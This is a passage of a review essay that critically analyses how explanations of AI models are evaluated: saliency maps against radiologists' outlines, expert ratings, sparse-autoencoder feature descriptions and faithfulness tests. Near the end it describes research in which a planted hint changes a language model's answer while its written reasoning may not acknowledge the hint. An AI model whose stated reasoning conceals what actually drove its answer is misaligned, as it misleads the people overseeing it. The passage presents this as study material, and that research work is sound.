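The three benchmark radiologists were certified in Vietnam, while the two who drew the reference apparently practised in the United States. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists are taught to recognise findings differently across institutions and regions. If the two groups followed different conventions, the benchmark radiologists scored lower than close colleagues of the reference radiologists would have, and the gap between Grad-CAM and such colleagues is wider than 24%. The study also reports one combined score for the three benchmark radiologists, which hides any differences among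 them.

The benchmark radiologists also knew which findings each X-ray contained. This made the comparison fairer, because a saliency map is also made for a named finding, but it removed any disagreement about whether the finding was present. In *CheXthought* (2026), a large collection of chest X-ray readings, at least two people independently read each of 22,712 X-rays, and their agreement on whether the space between the lungs was widened had a kappa of only 0.36. In Saporta and colleagues' study, readers who already knew that it was widened had a hit rate of 96%. The two studies used different readers and X-rays, but the contrast suggests that people can disagree about whether a finding is present and still point to the same place once they are told it is there.

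The main results also include only X-rays for which both the reference and the map or reader marked a region, so they measure how well the maps locate findings that the network has recognised. Saporta and colleagues excluded the rest so that the network's classification errors would not lower the maps' scores. When they included X-rays where the network had missed a finding or reported one that was absent, Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly worse than the radiologists' for seven findings instead of five. This wider analysis is closer to what a doctor would see in practice.

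### Mammograms and lung CT

Studies of other types of scan report similar-looking figures that measure different things. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI performs worse on breast cancers that radiologists find hard to locate. Two radiologists with over 20 years' experience separately drew boxes around the cancers in 856 cases. They knew that every case contained cancer and could consult the pathology reports. The researchers sorted the cases into four levels by how closely the corners of the two boxes matched.

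| Agreement between the radiologists' boxes | Cancers detected by GMIC | Cancers detected by GLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 95.5% | 93.2% |
| Substantial | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| Moderate | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| Poor | 90.8% | 87.5% |

GMIC and GLAM are two AI models that produce a saliency map along with their prediction. Both detected fewer of the cancers that the radiologists had boxed differently from one another. Tumour size may explain part of this trend, because small cancers are harder to box consistently and harder for GMIC to detect. In a related analysis, GMIC detected 88.2% of the smallest cancers and 94.7% of the largest.

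The radiologists disagreed about the location in 54 cases. GMIC's map agreed with at least one of them in 47 of these cases, and GLAM's in 45. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI could help when two readers disagree, but matching either of two locations is easy, especially for a map that highlights a lot of tissue. GLAM sometimes highlighted breasts that contained no cancer. These counts should also be compared with a human benchmark, such as how often a third radiologist would have agreed with at least one of the first two.

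Jiang and colleagues' formulas and results compare GMIC's maps with GLAM's, although they write in their abstract that they used two similarity measures to compare the maps with the radiologists' annotations. On one measure, the similarity was 0.961 for cases with almost perfect agreement between the radiologists and 0.947 for cases with poor agreement. This measure compares histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness but ignore where those pixels are, so two maps with identical bright spots on opposite sides of the breast would score a perfect 1. The figures therefore cannot show how well either model's map matches a radiologist's box.

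*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines, and a hit rate of 0.91. This doesn't show that Grad-CAM matches radiologists, even though the IoU equals their best score in Saporta and colleagues' study, because the two scores come from different tasks. The radiologists' score was for enlarged hearts on X-rays, where the target is large and the chest's structures overlap, while the Grad-CAM score is for lung tumours on thin CT slices.

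Nady and colleagues also don't report the IoU between radiologists' outlines of the same tumours. They report kappas of 0.88 to 0.91 for detecting a lesion and an intraclass correlation of 0.89 for its size, but two radiologists could agree perfectly on a lesion's presence and size and still outline different areas.

It is also unclear which images the 0.72 covers. Of the 912 test images, 456 came from patients without cancer and had no tumour to outline. If each of those had counted as 0, the mean could not have exceeded 0.5. If each had counted as 1, a perfect match because the map was blank, the mean for the other half would be only 0.44. The reported spread of 0.08 suggests that the researchers left these images out, since a mixture of 1s and values around 0.44 would vary much more. The 0.72 would then come from only 12 patients, with 38 images each.

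### Newer models that point to findings

Saporta and colleagues' scores are for networks that only classify images, but many newer systems combine images with text. In *XBench*, Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that had learned to match images with written descriptions. They mapped the image regions that each model linked to the name of a finding and compared these maps with radiologists' marks. Like Grad-CAM's maps, these were reasonably good for large, well-defined findings and much worse for small or diffuse ones. Maps from models trained on chest X-rays matched the radiologists' marks better than maps from models trained on general images.

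*Beyond Diagnosis* allows a closer comparison because it reused Saporta and colleagues' X-rays, reference and human benchmark. Its grid had 64 cells, and each prompt named the finding to locate.

| | Mean hit rate, nine findings |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma (a medical model) | 17.7% |
| Random cell | 11.9% |

The scoring rules differ slightly. A radiologist or Grad-CAM needed only a single point inside the outline, while a language model usually needed half a cell inside it, which is harder for narrow findings.

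A model can also score well on one finding by choosing roughly the same place every time. GPT-4 located 89% of enlarged hearts and GPT-5 located 72%, but GPT-4 consistently chose cells near the centre of the image, where the heart usually is. On edema, which varies more in position, GPT-4 kept choosing a central cell and scored 42%, while GPT-5 scored 64%. When a radiologist reviewed the misses on frontal X-rays, only 6.3% of GPT-5's answers were in anatomically implausible places, compared with 18.0% of GPT-4's. Most of GPT-5's errors were therefore near misses or plausible guesses, although it once placed a pneumothorax in the shoulder.

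MedGemma's average rose to 32.0% when the researchers showed it three examples first, so some of its poor performance came from the unfamiliar task. All these results are from 2025, and newer models could well do better.

Researchers can also use radiologists' marks without asking a model for a location. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, blacked out the region a radiologist had marked to see whether the model still reported the finding. They then covered an area of the same size in a far corner of the image instead.

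| Model | Correct answers that changed: marked region covered | Corner covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% |

The marked region clearly mattered more to these models than the corner did, but most of their correct answers did not change when it was covered. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one marked region and the researchers covered only one of them. This does not explain why so many answers stayed the same, because only 13% to 38% of answers changed in the other 276 cases.

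Lotfinia and colleagues also had two radiologists answer yes-or-no questions about 200 X-rays. The radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, and the AI systems 50% to 73%. The labels used as correct answers were based on earlier radiology reports, so some of the radiologists' apparent errors may be disagreements with whoever wrote the report.

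## Does it help to ask experts to judge the explanation directly?

In most of the studies so far, experts marked the evidence without seeing the model's explanation. Researchers can instead show experts the explanation and ask them to name what it depicts or rate how good it is. This saves the work of outlining, and it suits explanations that have no natural outline, such as a generated image or a sentence about what one part of a network responds to. But researchers can use one set of outlines to score any number of new saliency maps, while ratings apply only to the maps the experts saw. Experts may also approve of an explanation because it is persuasive.

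### Naming images that a network has generated

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used two methods to make images meant to show what a network had learned, then asked pathologists to name the tissue in them.

A class visualization starts as a random image. A program repeatedly adjusts the image to raise a trained classifier's score for one class, such as fat or muscle, while the classifier stays the same. After 8,192 rounds, the image contains patterns that the classifier strongly associates with that class. The images for fat show large empty bubbles with thin walls, much like real fat under a microscope.

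An activation atlas shows many patterns at once. The researchers ran the training images through the network and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at a middle layer. They arranged the activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. For each cell, they then generated an image that produces roughly those average activations.

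Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, independently labeled each image or marked it as uncertain. For nine types of large-bowel tissue, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.75 on real images, 0.31 on class visualizations and 0.58 on the atlas. If the nine types were equally common, two pathologists would agree on about 78% of the real images and 39% of the class visualizations.

Agreement on real images is the right comparison because it shows how hard the labels are to apply. A kappa of 0.31 on its own could mean that the generated images are unclear or that pathologists can't tell these tissues apart. Since the same pathologists reached 0.75 on real tissue, most of the shortfall must come from the generated images. Agreement on generated images could in principle exceed 0.75, because they might exaggerate a tissue's typical features and be easier to name than real images.

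The drop doesn't show why the images are unclear. The classifier was right about 92% of real images, so it can distinguish the tissues. It may rely on patterns that pathologists don't recognise, or the method may draw familiar patterns badly. The pathologists often confused muscle with the connective tissue around a tumour. Both stain pink and contain long, thin cells, so the generated images may have reproduced a real similarity in this case.

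For cancers, Gustav and colleagues' abstract reports an atlas kappa of 0.82 for coarse groups and 0.11 for subtypes. These figures come from different atlases, one covering five cancers and the other eleven, so the gap reflects the change of atlas as well as the change from groups to subtypes.

| Atlas | Kappa, similar cancers merged | Kappa, subtypes separate |
|---|---|---|
| Five cancers | 0.82 | 0.59 |
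| Eleven cancers | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Within either atlas, asking for subtypes lowers kappa by about 0.25, and going from five cancers to eleven lowers it by almost twice as much. Part of the drop from asking for subtypes occurs because they include cancers of the colon and of the rectum, which look so similar that telling them apart is nearly impossible. If each of five cancers made up a fifth of the atlas, and the pathologists agreed perfectly except on colon and rectum, where they guessed between the two at random, kappa would fall from 1 to 0.75.

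Pathologists also agreed less about real images of the cancers than about real bowel tissue, so low agreement on the cancer atlases is weaker evidence against the generated images than the drop from 0.75 to 0.31.

### Naming what a saliency map points to

A saliency map shows doctors where to look, but they still have to work out what is there. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) tested whether radiologists would agree on what the highlighted regions showed. They used occlusion to map the regions that affected the AI's cancer score in lung screening scans from 20 patients, half of whom had cancer. Thirty-six radiologists drew boxes on the highlighted regions and described them in their own words. The researchers then grouped nearby boxes into 41 areas.

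The radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only 5 of the 41 areas (12%). This figure overstates their disagreement, because it seems to count only areas where nearly everyone agreed. With about 25 descriptions per area, if each radiologist independently gave the usual label 92% of the time, all 25 would match in only 12% of areas.

The average agreement rates are more informative. For benign cases, they were 72% when the AI was right and 66% when it mistook the case for cancer. For malignant cases, they were 70% when the AI was right and 50% when it was wrong. These differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only five errors. But even at 72%, more than a quarter of the radiologists gave a different label from the rest.

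Almost all the radiologists agreed when the highlighted area was a blood vessel, a rib or part of the diaphragm. They agreed less about possible tumours, where a doctor would most want to understand the AI's reasons. In the three benign cases that the AI had called cancer, most of the radiologists also described the highlighted area as a nodule, and some used words that suggest cancer. Seeing the map would probably not have helped them reject the false alarms.

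The study can't separate the effect of the map from the difficulty of the images. The radiologists saw only one slice from each scan, and a vessel cut crosswise can look like a nodule on a single slice. The instructions also defined red as a high probability of abnormality, which could have encouraged them to write "nodule". Researchers could have tested this by asking other radiologists to name the same areas without the colours, a comparison similar to the one Gustav and colleagues made with real images.

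### Rating heat maps

Ratings are even quicker to collect, but harder to interpret. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed three pathologists 100 of their model's predictions on images of stomach and bowel cancer, each with a heat map. The pathologists judged whether the model had focused on the structures they considered critical. They answered "consistent" 86.4% of the time on average, with individual rates between 84% and 89%.

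Whether 86% is impressive depends on how often the pathologists would have approved a wrong map. Feng and colleagues don't mention any decoys, such as a map made for a different image. Many of their images are small squares labelled as a single tissue type, so a map could highlight almost any part of a tumour square and still look right. If the pathologists had also accepted 80% of decoys, the real maps would have scored only six percentage points higher.

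The reported kappa of 0.79 is also puzzling, because the pathologists' answers imply a lower value. The three pathologists split on about 12% of the images. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so the average pair would have agreed on 92% of images. With 86.4% of answers positive, chance agreement is 76.5%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.765)/(1 − 0.765) = 0.66. Feng and colleagues also describe the 0.79 as agreement between the experts and the model, but the model produced no ratings of its heat maps to compare with the experts' answers.

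*Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (Vilouras, Stogiannidis and colleagues, 2026) allows a better check because its X-rays also had reference boxes. Two radiologists rated about 400 heat maps from 1 (mostly irrelevant regions) to 5 (almost only relevant regions) without seeing the boxes. The researchers correlated these ratings with two measures of how well each map matched its box.

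| Correlation with ratings | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The contrast-to-noise ratio is the difference between the map's average value inside and outside the box, divided by a measure of how much the values vary:

ratio = (mean inside − mean outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

This measure tracks the radiologists' ratings better than IoU does, perhaps because it uses the whole graded map, as the radiologists did when they looked at the colours. IoU's correlation of 0.46 with the ratings means that it accounts for only about a fifth of their variation.

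Some of the remaining gap is noise in the ratings. Vilouras and colleagues report that the two radiologists gave nearly the same average rating (3.27 and 3.22), but not whether they agreed on individual maps. If their ratings correlated with each other at 0.5, even a perfect measure would be expected to correlate with one radiologist's ratings at only √0.5, or 0.71. Without the actual correlation between the radiologists, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to IoU.

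The radiologists also rated maps from a second model. When the two models' maps for the same X-ray were compared, the difference in IoU correlated with the difference in rating at 0.67, much more strongly than IoU correlated with rating across different X-rays. Comparing two maps of the same finding removes the effect of the finding's size. Small findings tend to have a lower IoU even when the map looks good to a radiologist. Ratings may therefore be more useful for choosing between two explanations of one case than for judging a single explanation.

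### Does seeing the explanation first change the verdict?

Experts who have seen a highlighted region may find reasons for it that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The LIDC radiologists, for instance, added far more marks than they removed after seeing their colleagues' marks. A heat map could likewise alert experts to something they had missed, or they might simply defer to it.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured such an influence. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had a language model write arguments for and against every answer. People rated how plausible each answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how the average rating differed from ratings other people gave without any argument. The first value in each cell is for questions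 about social situations, and the second is for questions about general common sense.

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people question how certain it is. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could also have contributed.

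These results suggest that supporting arguments made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They don't support the simpler claim that explanations inflate approval. Without arguments, right answers scored 1.76 points higher than wrong ones on the social questions and 1.94 points higher on the others. With a supporting argument, the gaps shrank to 1.03 and 1.05. If heat maps worked the same way, ratings would rise for bad maps and fall for good ones, and the average might hardly change.

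However, Palta and colleagues' participants rated answers, and the arguments they saw were meant to persuade them. In a heat map study, experts rate the explanation itself, and a pathologist with ten years' experience may be harder to sway about a tumour than a member of the public about a quiz question. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Vilouras and colleagues tested for the effect by having experts mark the evidence first. The radiologists in Vilouras and colleagues' study had at least read a phrase naming the finding and its location, so they had something to judge the map against.

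### Descriptions of features inside language models

For some explanations, such as descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, annotators can't mark the evidence in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's activations down into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs. Researchers usually have another language model write a short description of each feature, such as "words about cats". An annotator can't write a reference description before seeing what activates the feature, so they have to judge the model's description after seeing those inputs.

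Only a few studies measure whether people agree about such descriptions, and their samples are small. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two researchers independently rate descriptions of 40 features. The descriptions covered what activates a feature and what it makes the model more likely to write. For example, a feature might respond to "kitten" and promote "cute". The researchers also classified whether a feature's input and output had the same meaning, different but related meanings, or no clear connection.

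Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used no descriptions. Their task was to pick out the one passage among five that doesn't activate a feature. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two annotators judged descriptions of circuits (groups of components that work together on a task) and experiments proposed to test them.

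| What people judged | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|
| Whether a feature's description is good enough (Liu and colleagues) | kappa 0.83 |
| How a feature's input and output are related (Liu and colleagues) | kappa 0.58 |
| Which passage is the intruder (Paulo and Belrose) | correlation 0.87 |
| Quality of a circuit's description (*Circuit Explainers*) | kappa 0.80 |
| Whether an experiment tests the hypothesis (*Circuit Explainers*) | kappa 0.46 |

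People agreed well on whether a description fits and less well on questions that need more interpretation. The high values may not carry over to other raters. Liu and colleagues used two raters who had experience with such features, and chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high scores, which makes agreement easier than if the features were similar in quality. Paulo and Belrose did the labelling themselves, and their correlation is based on three to five tests per feature. In a larger set of 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

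Agreement "within one point" is a poor substitute for these statistics. Liu and colleagues' raters were within one point of each other on 92.5% of features, and their weighted kappa was 0.84. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), two people rated 30 language-model explanations of suspicious computer activity. They were within one point 93.3% of the time, but their weighted kappa was only 0.41.

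People can also agree on a description because it is vague. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that experts had described for an earlier project, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The experts had used only 235 different phrases and had described 101 of the features as "plural nouns". Two raters could both accept that phrase for all 101, although it doesn't explain how they differ from each other.

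Crowdsourcing provides more raters but adds mistakes. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied descriptions of neurons in image classifiers. Online workers asked whether an image contained a concept were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 10 of 1,000 images contained a lizard, one worker would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. If workers' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three would still wrongly mark about 46 images, and a majority vote of nine would wrongly mark about 3.

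Earlier studies largely avoided this problem by showing raters only the images that activated a neuron most strongly. But as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, raters then can't notice when many other images fit the description without activating the neuron. A description such as "animals" could get full marks for a neuron that responds only to lizards.

### Replacing the experts with a language model

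Researchers usually have a language model score the descriptions because there are thousands of features to check. Its scores can match human ratings well. Liu and colleagues' automated score correlated with their two raters at 0.81 and 0.78, not far below the 0.87 correlation between the raters. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of about 0.85 between people and a language model on the intruder test.

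The choice of statistic matters here too. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated an automated test on 30 features, predicting which texts would activate each one. Their predictions matched the language model's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting feature scores correlated at only 0.74. Each person made 15 predictions per feature, so there was about one mismatch for every two or three features, which is enough to change the ranking if most features have similar scores.

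A language model can also score well on a test that doesn't require the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which a language model reads a description and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the description. In half of the cases, the feature was active on the marked words. In the other half, a program had marked words in passages where the feature was inactive, with an average of 3.6 marked words compared with 1.9 in the first half.

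Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, the rule reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. A version that inferred this number from the marks scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a description is good, although Chen did not find that the published rankings of features were wrong.

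Chen then removed the giveaways and added the kind of decoy that Feng and colleagues' heat map study lacked, a description belonging to another feature. A model read a description and predicted how active each feature would be on ordinary passages cut at random points. Its predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 when it read the right description and at 0.013 when it read the decoy.

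## Does agreement with annotators show that an explanation is faithful?

Agreement with annotators does not show that an explanation is faithful, because annotators mark what convinces them and usually don't know what the model used. Suppose one hospital puts a metal marker in the corner of its X-rays, and its patients have more effusions than patients elsewhere. A classifier could learn to report an effusion whenever the marker is there. A faithful saliency map of this classifier would highlight the marker instead of the fluid, so its IoU with the annotators' markings would be 0.

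Suppose a faulty saliency method highlights both lungs on every X-ray, regardless of what the model used. If the lungs fill 40 cells of a grid and a large effusion fills 24 of those cells, the map gets an IoU of 24/40, or 0.60, not far below the radiologists' best average in the Stanford benchmark (0.72, for enlarged hearts). For a nodule that fills one cell, the same map would get only 0.025.

### Why a low score has no single cause

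The Stanford benchmark paper describes four combinations of good or bad models with good or bad saliency methods. Here, a good model uses the finding itself, and a good method correctly shows what the model used.

| | Good saliency method | Bad saliency method |
|---|---|---|
| Good model | High score | Low score |
| Bad model | Low score | Usually a low score, sometimes a high one |

Three of the four combinations of a good or bad model with a good or bad saliency method can produce a low score, so the score alone can't show whether the model or the method is at fault. A low score is useful when a good method exposes a bad model. The researchers worry most about the opposite case, where a hospital rejects a good model because of a bad saliency method.

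They list two faults together only as a cause of low scores. Dembinsky and colleagues discuss the same combinations and point out that two faults can also produce a convincing map. This would happen if the classifier relied on the marker and the faulty method highlighted the lungs.

It is easy to wrongly blame the model for a low score. Suppose 80% of models and half of saliency methods are good, and a fault in either leads to a low score. If the faults are independent, 60% of model-method pairs score badly, but the model is at fault in only a third of those.

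Noise in the annotations also lowers scores, but correcting for it does not make the score a measure of faithfulness. Suppose the map that always highlights the lungs correlates with the annotators' average at 0.56, and the ceiling is 0.80. Dividing 0.56 by 0.80 raises the score to 0.70, but the map is still the same for every X-ray. Annotator noise limits only plausibility scores, and the faithful map of the marker would score near zero even if the annotators were perfectly reliable.

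Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for keeping human judgement out of faithfulness tests, because people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against using the correct labels in these tests, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

In their view, an explanation may help people make better decisions and still be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its predictions.

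### When the model is accurate

The best argument for trusting a plausible map depends on the model being accurate. If researchers have also ruled out shortcuts such as the marker, the model is probably using signs of disease. Doctors know many of these signs, so a map that highlights what doctors would mark is probably faithful.

Some of Chapagai and colleagues' results fit this argument. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Their convolutional network ranked patients almost as well at Stanford as at the NIH, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.824 compared with 0.857. It did better in Hanoi than at the NIH, so shortcuts that exist only at the NIH can't explain most of its accuracy. Its Grad-CAM maps also had a higher hit rate on the Stanford findings that the network detected (0.687) than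 on all the annotated findings there (0.541), as we would expect if correct detections depend on the finding itself.

However, the other network, a vision transformer, showed the opposite pattern. Its hit rate was 0.151 on the findings it detected and 0.368 on all findings. The argument also depends on several assumptions that are hard to check.

Testing at other hospitals rules out only shortcuts that differ between hospitals. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model that detects tubes could be accurate at every site.

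A model could also detect effusions from only the curved upper edge of the fluid, while radiologists outline all of the fluid. A map that filled the radiologists' outline would then include areas the model didn't use.

Finally, the model's accuracy is no evidence that the saliency method works. In the Stanford benchmark, a network detected tubes and pacemakers almost perfectly, but its maps located them poorly. Chapagai and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction, and SHAP, which divides the credit for the prediction among the pixels. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP mostly agreed on which decisions had maps concentrated on the chest, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79. LIME's correlations with the other two were only 0.06 to 0.45, so if the methods are meant to show the same thing,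 at least one of them is wrong.

### Do plausible maps accompany correct decisions?

If a plausible map were a sign that the model had used real evidence of disease, plausible maps should accompany correct decisions more often than wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 X-rays, recording each model's decisions on up to 12 findings per X-ray, or 303,768 decisions per model. A model flagged a finding if the probability it assigned exceeded a threshold tuned on NIH data. Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of the flags were wrong.

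On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also located, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

A hospital has no radiologist's outline for a new X-ray, so the researchers also needed a measure of plausibility that a computer could calculate. They used a program to outline the chest and calculated

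enrichment = share of the map's heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, enrichment is 1.6. An even spread of heat gives 1.

They then measured how well enrichment separated correct flags from wrong ones. The table gives areas under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Confidence is how far the model's output is from the threshold.

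| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Convolutional network, confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Convolutional network, change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, enrichment alone | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer, change from adding enrichment | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

The changes are relative to an error detector that combined confidence with how much the prediction changed when the researchers mirrored the X-ray. They fitted this detector on NIH patients, with and without enrichment. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

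For the convolutional network, the relationship between plausibility and correctness reversed between hospitals. Among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. The rule fitted at the NIH therefore made error detection worse in Hanoi.

Refitting the rule with labels from Hanoi changed the weight on enrichment from −0.071 to +0.348, but didn't clearly improve the detection of wrong flags. Confidence was more useful than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would have reduced this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment.

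Local refitting improved detection of missed findings by as much as 0.052, for the transformer at Stanford. But Chapagai and colleagues conclude that a hospital with labelled local cases should use them to adjust its thresholds and confidence scores. With the NIH threshold, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of edema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well.

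The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal, because enrichment was almost uninformative within a typical finding at both the NIH and Hanoi (median areas of 0.51 and 0.53). Suppose maps of enlarged hearts are always concentrated on the chest, and most heart flags are wrong at one hospital but right at another. Concentrated maps will then accompany errors at the first hospital and correct decisions at the second, even though concentration doesn't help distinguish right heart flags from wrong ones at either. Some of the NIH flags counted as wrong may also have been right, because the labels there came from written reports and contain errors.

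The study is good evidence that a map staying inside the chest is not a sign of a correct decision. But enrichment is a loose measure of plausibility, since a map that highlights the wrong lung can still have high enrichment. A comparison with radiologists' outlines might have separated the flags better.

The study also tested whether decisions were correct, rather than whether the maps were faithful, and a faithful map can accompany a wrong decision. Grad-CAM on the convolutional network shows how. It keeps the positive part of a map whose values add up exactly to the network's score for the finding, apart from a constant:

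sum of map values = number of cells × (score − constant)

The full map therefore correctly divides the score among the cells of the network's last layer. When the network wrongly predicts disease in a healthy lung, the map correctly shows strong evidence inside the chest. But each cell depends on a wide area of the X-ray, so the map doesn't prove which pixels mattered.

### Tests that need no annotators

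Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the input or the model and observing the effect. No explanation is likely to pass every test, because explanations simplify. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, instead of declaring a method faithful or unfaithful.

**Deleting or keeping the evidence.** For text, DeYoung and colleagues popularised two measures, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends to written explanations. Let p(all) be the model's probability for its prediction given the whole text, p(rest) the probability after the researcher deletes the highlighted words, and p(kept) the probability given only those words. Then

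comprehensiveness = p(all) − p(rest)

sufficiency = p(all) − p(kept)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a film review is negative. If its confidence falls to 30% without the highlighted words and to 90% with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.05.

Deletion tests can fail when the evidence is redundant. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "unwatchable" and either word is enough for the model, deleting one changes nothing. An explanation that highlights only "dreadful" would get a comprehensiveness near zero, even though the model used that word. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, this kind of test assumes that each part of the input contributes independently.

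Texts with missing words also look different from normal texts, and a model can behave strangely on them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) uses a detector to recognise the altered texts, so that the model's output can change only during the test. On a dataset of medical evidence, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 for explanations based on attention, and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. The model's accuracy on normal texts stayed the same.

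**Randomising the model.** If a saliency map depends on what the model has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change the map. Chapagai and colleagues cite earlier work in which some methods' maps barely changed. Their own Grad-CAM maps passed this test. After they randomised the final layer, the new maps' average correlation with the originals was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

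The randomisation test can detect a map that mostly traces the edges in the image, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that highlighted what the model ignored would also produce different maps after randomisation. Grad-CAM also passed on the transformer, although its enrichment values there were largely unrelated to those of LIME and SHAP.

Researchers can also give the model a shortcut on purpose. They might add a small square to every training X-ray with an effusion, then confirm that the model's prediction changes when they remove the square. A faithful map should highlight the square. Because the researchers know what the model relies on, a low score on this test suggests a fault in the saliency method. But a method that finds a bright, compact square could still fail on a faint shadow.

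For language models, the cue is often a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor suggested answer B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. This is hard to judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer.

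| Classifier | Cases it labelled faithful |
|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% |
| Search for set phrases, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% |
| One language model that judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The gap was widest for hints that gave someone's opinion, where the panel's rate was 97.3% and the single language model's was 53.9%. Kappa between these two classifiers was only 0.06 for such hints. Most of the difference came from reasoning that mentioned the hint but didn't, as the single language model judged it, present the hint as a reason. The choice of classifier also changed the faithfulness ranking of the 12 AI models, one of which ranked first with the panel and seventh with the single language model.

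The hint can also change the reasoning that researchers want to study. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning step consequential if it changes the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. They estimated this by having the model finish its reasoning many times from each point. When a small model answered questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute, adding a hint reduced the share of responses with a consequential step from 58% to 15%. The hint often settled the answer before the reasoning began, so results from tests that use hints may not apply to the model's normal reasoning.

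### Can people judge whether written reasoning is faithful?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In several recent studies, people judged whether this text is faithful, but "faithful" means different things across the studies.

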